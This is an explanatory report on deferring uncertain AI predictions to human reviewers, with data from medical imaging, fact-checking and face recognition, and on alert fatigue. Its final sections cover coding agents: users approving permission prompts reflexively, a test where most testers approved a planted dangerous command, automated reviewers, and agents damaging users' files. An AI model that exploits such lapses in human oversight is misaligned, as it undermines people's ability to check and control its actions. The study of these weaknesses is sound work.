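The participants were not the original volunteers, so some of the drop may reflect less practice. The researchers also chose a sample on which the model was right exactly half the time, whereas it was right on 57.7% of all the deferred images. Participants were right on about 66% of the images that the model got right and about 51% of those it got wrong. Reweighting these figures to match all the deferred images puts the participants' accuracy at about 60%, only just past break-even.

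Reviewers added more in a study of lung nodules. In *Prediction Variability to Identify Reduced AI Performance in Cancer Diagnosis*, Alves, Bosma and colleagues (2023) compared 11 clinicians with a model that predicts whether a nodule is malignant. They measured uncertainty as the variation among an ensemble's predictions.

| Nodules | Model's accuracy (95% interval) | Clinicians' accuracy (95% interval) |
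|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 50% (37–64%) | 68% (60–76%) |
| Certain | 80% (76–85%) | 78% (70–87%) |

The difference was statistically significant on uncertain nodules but not on certain ones (P = .07). If a fifth of nodules were uncertain, the model alone would be right on 74% of all nodules and the clinicians alone on 76%. Giving clinicians only the uncertain ones would raise accuracy to 77.6%. A hospital that expected its clinicians to be as accurate on uncertain nodules as on certain ones (78%) would predict 79.6% and overestimate the gain over the model by more than half.

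In the ovarian ultrasound study by Konuk and colleagues, the 66 doctors also made more errors on tumors that the model was unsure about, but they still beat the model on the least certain ones. The model did better than the doctors when it was more certain. Referring cases to doctors therefore improved the combined results only up to a certain share, and referring more made them worse. Measured by F1, the best share was 5% with one type of model and 40% with another. It was larger for hospitals and ultrasound devices absent from the training data.

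Stricter filtering can also make the remaining errors harder for people to catch. A face-recognition algorithm scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match when the score passes a threshold. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people to check pairs from four commercial algorithms. Each person saw nine pairs showing different people whom the algorithm had scored as similar, and three pairs showing the same person. At thresholds where the algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At stricter thresholds, where it wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, they accepted 21%.

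The reviewers still caught 79% of false matches at the strictest settings. The paper's figures show that the share of errors missed more than doubled, although its discussion describes detection as falling by more than half. A strict threshold removes the easy errors and leaves pairs of people who look very alike. Reviewers' performance also differed between algorithms that were about equally accurate, so an organization that relies on human review may want to test how well people catch a model's errors before buying it.

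These reviewers were checking matches, not uncertain predictions, but the break-even condition still applies. They recognized only 67% of the true matches. If 10 of 1,000 matches were false, reviewers with these rates would catch about 8 and wrongly reject about 330 true ones. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the study used the true matches with the lowest scores, and participants may have leaned toward answering "different" because most pairs showed different people. The study also used only 39 distinct pairs.

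### A fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran the most complete test of deferral with real reviewers in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). They first measured how well people do at each level of AI uncertainty. They used those results to design deferral policies and predict the policies' accuracy, then tested the policies on new participants.

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates. The first stage, in July 2024, had 1,501 participants, who each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, and they could use other sources. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a $20 prize.

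Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. These averages hide large differences between statements:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI's answer | Accuracy of people who saw that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People beat the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that band, they would have done better by accepting its answer. With two classes, the band roughly matches entropy above 0.9 bits, so an entropy flag would pick out nearly the same statements.

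People lost accuracy outside the band mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they rated definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that perfect reasoning from the same information would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only the overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, and correcting only the weight people gave to the AI would have added 0.1. An earlier study led by Agarwal found the opposite among radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident. Professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do.

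### From the first stage to the second

Agarwal and colleagues predicted the accuracy of other policies by assuming that a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability they are told. Under this assumption, people who learn only that 57% of the statements they are checking are true should do as well as people who see an AI probability of 57%. The first-stage curve can then be used to predict the accuracy of any policy, including untested ones.

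The second stage, in September 2024, tested five policies. Each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each policy, for 80,000 judgments in total.

| Policy | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides outside 0.33–0.69, people decide the rest | AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides up to 0.39 and from 0.68, people decide the rest | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
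| People decide everything | AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three signals: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Under the first two policies, the accuracy figures combine the AI's answers and the people's. All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the result. The largest gap was in the last row, where people did better than predicted. The researchers think this is probably because statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people, which the assumption ignores.

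Deferral produced small gains. The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points and human decisions with AI assistance by 2.6 points, both statistically significant differences. A classifier that combined people's ratings with the AI's probabilities on every statement was right 75.3% of the time. Splitting the statements between the AI and people therefore achieved nearly all the accuracy available from combining their judgments.

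### With a better model

The first-stage curve describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could apply it to a newer AI without recruiting anyone. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-2026 model, with web search, on 5,000 of the statements. All the figures in this table are estimates for that sample:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
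| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Before rounding, the gain from deferral over full automation drops from 2.3 points to 0.4. People still receive about one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edge of the band, where people are barely better than the AI. Letting people decide every statement would now lower performance by more than three points.

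Even the 0.4-point estimate may be optimistic. It assumes that people would do as well on statements where Sol's uncertainty is high as they did on those where GPT-4o's was high. If the better model settles the easier cases, as a stricter threshold does in face recognition, the remaining statements may be harder for people too. Some may have no clear answer. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. On the other hand, professional fact-checkers could do considerably better than the untrained participants used to produce the curve, who spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement.

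### Should reviewers see the model's answer?

A reviewer who sees the model's answer has more information but may check it less carefully. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on statements where the AI was certain than on those where it gave a probability of 50%. When people decided every case, the benefit of the information still outweighed the lost effort, and showing them the AI's probability raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

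Showing reviewers the AI's probability helps less on flagged cases and also reduces their effort less. When people decided only the uncertain statements, seeing the probability improved overall accuracy by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. This makes sense because a probability near 50% contains almost no information about a yes-or-no answer. Across all statements with an AI probability between 0.25 and 0.75, people who saw it spent about one second less than people who did not, compared with seven seconds less when it was above 0.75.

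When there are many classes, the model's answer could be more useful to a reviewer, even on a flagged case. A model that has narrowed a hundred species to two is still highly uncertain about the answer, but it has ruled out the other 98.

Bondi and colleagues tested what to tell reviewers by attaching one of four messages to each deferred image. They give exact accuracies for the first two, and their averages imply the others:

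| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Participants may have concentrated harder when they knew the model had deferred, but the study did not record how long they took. The prediction hurt accuracy because participants followed it more readily when it was wrong. Without the deferral message, the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on images the model got wrong. Participants were less likely to already have the right answer on the images the model got wrong, so a wrong prediction had more chance to change their minds.

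That result depends on the sample, in which half the predictions were wrong. If the two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help whenever more than 63% of the flagged answers were right, or equivalently, when flag precision was below 37%. Many of the queues described earlier meet that condition. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their findings will carry over to other datasets or to more expert reviewers. The message in their study also gave only a prediction, such as "no animal present", while the fact-checkers saw a probability that made it obvious how uncertain the AI was. The exact probability may not matter much, since three coarse signals worked as well as the full range when people decided every statement.

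A notice that the model has deferred can also mislead people. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of the three, and the AI gave a separate score for each. One group saw every score. For the other group, the system withheld some scores and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. About 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. These are the results for the conditions whose scores the system would withhold:

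| | No AI | AI's scores shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is the automation bias that deferral should prevent. Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. Some may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions whose scores remained visible. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference.

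The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The difference in overall accuracy between no AI and deferral was not statistically significant. Even so, a hospital that measures its doctors' accuracy without AI may overestimate how well they will do when a model defers to them. Jabbour and colleagues point out that most evaluations of deferral assume doctors are equally accurate in both situations.

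The results from Jabbour and colleagues are compatible with the finding that fact-checkers relied too little on the AI. Giving any weight to a wrong prediction does harm, and nearly all the predictions they studied were wrong. In an ordinary queue, where most flagged answers are right, following the model would often help.

In the breast screening study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers made up much, but not all, of the difference in accuracy between an AI first reader and radiologists. The AI was right 74.0% of the time as first reader, compared with an average of 84.5% for radiologists. After a second reader made the final decision, accuracy was 80.8% for exams the AI had read first and 85.0% for exams a radiologist had read first.

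Another design uses the AI only when the reviewer is uncertain. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists working alone had an AUC of 83.0, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Substituting the AI's score only where they were uncertain raised this to 84.3. Using the AI alone gave 85.9, and combining both scores gave 88.4. When the model is better than the reviewers overall, as it was here, the reviewers' confident answers may need checking as well.

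According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias. These rules take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

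## How much work the flags save

Researchers usually report the work saved as coverage, which is based on the number of cases. They can also measure the minutes reviewers spend and the difficulty of each remaining case. Removing 38% of cases tends to save less than 38% of the minutes, because the cases a model can decide alone are usually the easy ones, which people read quickly.

### The Dutch mammography study

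Verboom and colleagues, whose screening strategy provided the first example of a flag, used 41,469 exams from 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Radiologists had found 332 cancers at screening. Another 34 were interval cancers, which appear between a normal result and the next screening.

The researchers compared eight uncertainty scores, some based on Monte Carlo dropout and some on the model's ordinary output. On half of the data, they looked for thresholds that sent the fewest exams to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading. Three of the eight scores made this possible. The best was the entropy score from that first example. On the other half of the data, the strategies compared as follows:

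| Strategy | Exams read by radiologists | Recalls per 1,000 exams | Cancers found per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every exam | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Radiologists read uncertain exams | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| Radiologists read exams with the highest malignancy scores | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |
| AI alone | 0% | 52.8 | Similar |

The rates are per thousand, so a recall rate of 23.6 means recalling about one woman in 42. HealthDay printed the rate as 23.6 percent, which would be almost one in four.

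The third row uses the same model without an uncertainty score. Sending only the most suspicious exams to radiologists saved them from reading 9% of exams, compared with 38% for the uncertainty flags.

The model performed much better on exams where its predictions were certain, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 where they were uncertain. On the certain exams, it found 85.4% of cancers and double reading found 88.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but those exams included only about 77 cancers, too few to rule out a modest disadvantage. The strategy would have missed only one screen-detected cancer because of a certain prediction, that of the 52-year-old woman described earlier.

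Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be flagged, according to RSNA, so the flags might save less work in a program that invites younger women.

Under this strategy, the AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom suggests that women may find the strategy more acceptable if radiologists review those exams too. That would add very little work. Only about 4.5 in every 1,000 exams fall into this group, so radiologists would read about 62.4% of exams instead of 61.9%.

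Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably will not carry over exactly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each exam. Even if the model could decide the same 38% of exams there, it would save 381 readings per 1,000 exams, half of the 762 it saves with double reading.

### From exams to minutes

A German study by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, measured reading time, which the Dutch study did not. It followed screening at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Software labeled 56.7% of exams "normal", but radiologists still read all of them. Among women screened with AI support, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams labeled normal and 67 seconds on the others.

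Suppose those times applied to the Dutch exams, with 39 seconds for a certain exam and 67 for an uncertain one. For 1,000 exams with two readers each:

| | Exams read | Average seconds per reading | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read every exam | 1,000 | 56 | 31.3 |
| Radiologists read uncertain exams | 619 | 67 | 23.0 |

Radiologists would read 38% fewer exams but save only 26% of their reading time. The 26% figure assumes they would read the uncertain exams as quickly as before. If having no easy exams slowed them to 91 seconds per reading, they would save no time.

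The German times are only a rough guide. The "normal" label indicates low suspicion, not low uncertainty, and radiologists could see it, which may have made them read faster. The Dutch model's uncertainty was also low for some women it would recall, whose images probably take longer to read. The median times were much shorter than the averages, at 16 seconds for exams labeled normal and 30 for those without any label or alert, so a few long readings account for much of the total.

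Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the exams labeled normal, which they describe as a 56.7% reduction in workload. At the measured times, this would save about 43% of reading time. Of the 2,881 cancers in total, the program would have missed the 45 that radiologists found among those exams.

This kind of selection would also raise the cancer rate among the exams radiologists read, from 6.2 per 1,000 in the full set to 14.2 per 1,000 in the exams left to read. The Dutch flags would not have done this, because cancer was about as common among flagged exams as among the rest.

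Automating one task can also create more of another. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested a Google AI on past exams of 45,602 women at two British centers. The AI replaced the second reader on every exam, regardless of uncertainty, and this halved the number of human readings. But it disagreed with the first reader more often than the human second reader had. Arbitrations, in which a pair of readers decides whether to recall a woman, rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the center that arbitrates only disagreements and 22% at the one that arbitrates every recall.

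Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. They divide the time saved by the original time for first and second readings. If the original time also includes the arbitrations people were already doing, the reduction is about 34%. The AI could not process another 8.7% of exams, which would still need two human readers.

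### Prostate MRI

Fransen, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, tested a similar strategy on 1,612 past MRI scans from three centers. Fifteen networks scored each scan for clinically significant cancer, and radiologists would read only the uncertain scans. The researchers compared two uncertainty scores. One uses the distance between the average prediction and 0.5, which ranks scans in the same order as entropy would. The other is the standard deviation of the 15 predictions, which measures how much the networks disagree.

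Predictive entropy and interval width can give opposite results for the same patient. In one example, the networks' average predicted probability of cancer was 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Predictive entropy would flag this scan at all three centers because 0.70 is too close to 0.5. Interval width would not flag it at two of them because the networks' predictions varied little.

In the table below, sensitivity is the share of significant cancers that radiologists found, and specificity is the share of patients without a significant cancer whom they cleared.

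| | Center A | Center B | Center C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 689 | 723 | 200 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 83% | 86% | 95% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 58% | 54% | 78% |
| Review rate, average score | 33% | 34% | 38% |
| Review rate, disagreement score | 67% | 66% | 69% |
| AUC on unflagged scans, average score | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| AUC on unflagged scans, disagreement score | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

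None of the differences in AUC were statistically significant. The disagreement score left about half as many scans to the model, so its higher AUC at two centers may come partly from a stricter threshold. At center A, it flagged twice as many scans without any improvement.

The model might still be worse than radiologists on the scans these thresholds leave unflagged, so Fransen and colleagues also tested how much work a hospital could safely save. They ranked the scans by disagreement and gave the model the most certain 10%, then 20%, and so on. They required the model's sensitivity to be significantly higher than the radiologists', but allowed its specificity to be up to ten percentage points lower. Under those criteria, the model could replace radiologists on 20% of scans at center A and 10% at center B, but there was no significant result at center C. When they allowed specificity to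 fall by only five points, no center had a significant reduction in workload.

The strategy saved work without missing more cancers, but it produced more false positives. Center A had 514 visits without significant cancer. If specificity fell by ten percentage points across all of them, the strategy would add about 51 false positives while sparing radiologists from reading 138 scans. False positives can lead to unnecessary biopsies, which would offset some of the work saved in radiology.

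The scans the model took over were not necessarily quick to read. At center A, 77% of them had a finding that radiologists had rated at least 3 on the standard five-point scale of suspicion, compared with only 15% at center C.

The results probably understate how well the model did compared with the radiologists. Patients whose scans the radiologists rated 1 or 2 had no biopsy and counted as free of significant cancer. If the model found a cancer that a radiologist had missed on one of those scans, its answer counted as a false positive.

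### Brain hemorrhage and prevalence

Researchers at Stanford built a monitor for software that detects brain bleeds on CT scans. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* explains that five additional models read each scan alongside the main one. The uncertainty score depends on how many of them agree with the main model, so a hospital can use the monitor with commercial software that does not reveal its probabilities.

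The researchers tested the monitor on more than 2,900 scans, with one commercial and one open-source main model. In more than half of the cases, the monitor supported greater confidence in the main model's answer. In 4% of cases, the main model was wrong and the monitor missed the error. If that 4% is a share of all scans, it amounts to about 116 missed errors and does not mean that the monitor caught 96% of errors.

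Radiologists still read every scan under this system. It could save them time on answers that the five models support, but the analysis weighed gains in accuracy against false alarms and did not compare reading times with and without the monitor. On scans with bleeding, accuracy improved by up to 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, report that flags on the main model's "bleeding" answers were worthwhile at every prevalence (the share of patients who have bleeding). Flags on "no bleeding" answers gave modest gains where bleeding was common, as in emergency departments, but false alarms often outweighed the gains where it was rare, as among inpatients and outpatients.

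An invented example shows why. Suppose the main model finds 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of other patients. The monitor flags half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. For 1,000 scans, with rounded figures:

| Prevalence | Model's answer | Wrong answers | Right answers | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No bleeding | 30 | 665 | 15 | 33 |
| 2% | No bleeding | 2 | 931 | 1 | 47 |
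| 30% | Bleeding | 35 | 270 | 18 | 14 |
| 2% | Bleeding | 49 | 18 | 25 | 1 |

At 2% prevalence, a radiologist would have to recheck 48 "no bleeding" answers to find one missed bleed. Flags on "bleeding" answers become more precise as prevalence falls, because a larger share of those answers is wrong. For outpatient scans, a hospital could therefore use a stricter threshold for flagging "no bleeding" answers than it uses for emergency scans, or not flag those answers at all.

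In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested a different program on 2,960 past head scans from a German university hospital. The program reported bleeding on 395 scans and missed 20 of 314 bleeds. They then treated every answer with a confidence below 60% as a possible bleed, which added 73 scans for radiologists to review. The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent, but the added reviews caught between three and seven of the missed bleeds, so at most one in ten of the extra flags was correct.

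If radiologists read only the 395 positive scans and the 73 uncertain ones, they would read 16% of the total and miss about 16 bleeds in the rest. The original radiology reports missed 15, but the comparison may be misleading because an additional radiologist rechecked only the scans where the program and the report disagreed. Any bleed that both missed counted as a normal scan, and these bleeds would matter most if nobody read the program's confident negatives.

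### Flags in routine use

Texas uses uncertainty flags when scoring written answers in its state exams. A computer scores every answer first, and people then rescore about a quarter of them, including those scored with low confidence. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

That is a large saving in staff, but the confidence threshold accounts for only part of the remaining work. At least 25% of the answers to any question go to people, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional service center for Texas schools. These include blank, very short and off-topic answers as well as low-confidence ones.

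The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* found that the computer scored low-confidence answers poorly, and presents this as evidence that the threshold picks out answers that are hard to score. If they are also hard for people, each may take longer to score than the average answer did before. We can't tell from the number of scorers hired whether this happened.

In their German mammography study, Eisemann and colleagues measured reading times during routine screening, but only for exams read with the AI software, so they could not calculate how many minutes it saved. The radiologists also read every exam, so the study did not test what happens when they no longer read the easy ones.

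In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, British researchers simulated replacing the second reader with Google's mammography AI and found that this reduced reading time by 32%. They then ran the AI on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that the thresholds needed recalibration, so any saving calculated with the old thresholds would have been unreliable at those sites.

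*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found that studies in this field, too, rarely measured human review as work, though they commonly presented it as a safeguard. An AI that collects a patient's history may shorten the consultation, but a nurse may then spend the time saved checking transcripts and calling patients back. The review recommends measuring the whole episode, from the start of a task until someone has verified that it is complete.

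### What past cases cannot show

The Dutch, prostate and Würzburg results come from simulations on past cases, and the Stanford analysis did not measure a change in radiologists' working time either. In the Dutch and prostate simulations, researchers combined the AI's answers on unflagged cases with the decisions radiologists had already made on the flagged ones. Those radiologists had read the flagged cases mixed in with easy ones, and nobody had told them a model was uncertain. The simulations assume the radiologists would have made the same decisions under the flagging system.

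The German study gives reason to doubt that assumption. Radiologists could choose for each exam whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read all the exams labeled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software initially could not enlarge all four images together, which helps with suspicious exams. This habit, which a simulation on past readings could not have revealed, left more cancers in the comparison group and forced the researchers to change their statistical analysis.

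Simulations also provide little evidence of how reviewers cope with a harder mix of cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model classified images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training images. It was right on 68.3% of all images and on 85.2% of the quarter it was most certain about, which implies about 63% on the rest. Those remaining images would go to experts, and they contained most of the abnormalities that the model had trouble finding. People may be less accurate on such a queue than on ordinary cases, as the earlier studies of flagged cases found, and a long run of hard cases could tire them.

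Delay is another cost that totals from past data leave out. Flagged cases arrive irregularly, and some take much longer than others. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and random reading times, the average number of hours from a case's arrival to its decision is

1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

A reviewer who can handle six cases an hour and receives five takes an average of one hour to return a decision. If the flags increase by a tenth, to 5.5 an hour, the average doubles to two hours. If arrivals stay at five but harder cases take 12 minutes each instead of 10, the reviewer can handle only five an hour, and the backlog keeps growing. If a shift in the data raised flags as sharply as in the lung nodule study, from 10% of cases to 27%, this reviewer would receive 13.5 cases an hour.

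## Alert fatigue: what many false alarms do to reviewers

At least four mechanisms can cause alert fatigue, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

### Four mechanisms

The cry-wolf effect is distrust that people learn from false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of them or none. Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while a person who answers all of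 them is right 75% of the time.

Habituation is a declining response to a repeated alert, and it can occur even if every alert is correct. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of alerts that prompted clinicians to recruit patients for a trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

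People lose vigilance as they spend time on a task. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale, in which mammogram readers' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Distrust of alarms is unlikely to explain the drop, since the task was simply to read films.

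People also miss rare targets because they are rare, even when they are rested and no alarm has misled them. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, describe an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting phishing emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless. In Layman and Roden's own experiment, on security alarms, the median participant caught 83% of true alarms when half of the alarms were true and 86% when only 14% were. Most of the review queues described earlier had a flag precision well above 1%, but a more accurate model with the same review rate would bring precision closer to 1%.

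### Drug warnings and hospital alarms

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts in their decision-support systems, according to research cited by Ancker and colleagues. These rates do not prove fatigue, because an override can be correct, as when a doctor dismisses a warning about two drugs that the patient has safely taken together for years. When the event an alert warns about is rare, most alerts are false and even a careful clinician will override most of them.

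Better evidence comes from studies that measure how responses change with the number or repetition of alerts. Ancker and colleagues did this using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. They compared clinicians with each other, adjusting for differences such as how sick their patients were.

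| Difference between clinicians | Reminders accepted |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% fewer |
| Share of repeated reminders 5 percentage points higher | 10% fewer |
| 100 more visits a year | No significant difference |

The percentages are relative, so a clinician who would accept 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept about 14% at four. A reminder counted as repeated if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

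The researchers also followed six new reminders after launch and found no pattern of decline, unlike the study of trial recruitment. Their results therefore suggest that the problem is the number and repetition of alerts in a visit, more than total workload or how long an alert has been in use.

But clinicians may decline repeated reminders for reasons other than fatigue. A clinician who had a good reason to decline a reminder in March may still have it in June. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not judge more than a million alerts one by one. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with a simple overload account. Clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall.

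Other hospital studies mostly agree that alerts are a burden, but they give weaker evidence about the cause. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. But the study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses at one point in time, so other differences between their jobs could explain the result.

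Bad timing can also lead people to dismiss useful alerts. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly closed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Some reported less fatigue from alerts they never relied on because they found them so unhelpful. Low reported fatigue can therefore mean that people have stopped paying attention.

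### A survey of radiologists

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely. Their software marks suspected brain bleeds, and they read every scan, with or without an alert.

| Opinion | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| False positives are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
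| The time spent on false positives outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| Frequent false positives cause second-guessing | 30.8% |
| The AI is trustworthy when it conflicts with a first impression | 3.1% |
| A negative AI result leads to a less thorough reading | 6.2% |

The cry-wolf effect could explain the 3.1% figure, but so could the radiologists' well-founded confidence in their own readings. An alert that matters only when the radiologist already agrees with it will prevent few missed bleeds. Still, about a third of the respondents thought the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift.

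The survey measured opinions, and radiologists may not notice when they read less thoroughly. Its finding about second-guessing suggests that false alerts do some harm that override rates don't measure. A radiologist who eventually rejects a false alert may first have spent time on it, asked a colleague or doubted a correct reading.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Many coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, ask the user before running a command, so the user reviews dozens or hundreds of commands a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the same agent presents for approval.

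Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests reflexively, but an attentive reviewer might approve nearly as many. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that approves about 99% of the actions it checks. Software doesn't click through out of habit, so its high approval rate suggests that nearly all of the requests are harmless. The comparison is rough because the two companies' agents ask about different actions.

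Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a study environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation or loss of vigilance could produce that drop, but fatigue within the session explains little of the overall failure. Even early on, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If that rate had held throughout, about 17% would have rejected it overall, instead of 13.6%. The testers may already have had the habit of clicking "approve", found the command hard to read, or cared less because the code was not their own. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers already. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it offers an automated check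 that blocked 89% of the same commands.

Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions in Anthropic's agent start in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, for example by asking to run a script without showing its contents. Some reports involved both.

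Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry. The study therefore warns against treating repeated approvals as evidence of growing trust.

### A longer record from code review

Permission prompts take seconds to answer. Reviewing a finished piece of code takes longer and is closer to handling a flagged case. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for about seven months. All of them repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on public software projects.

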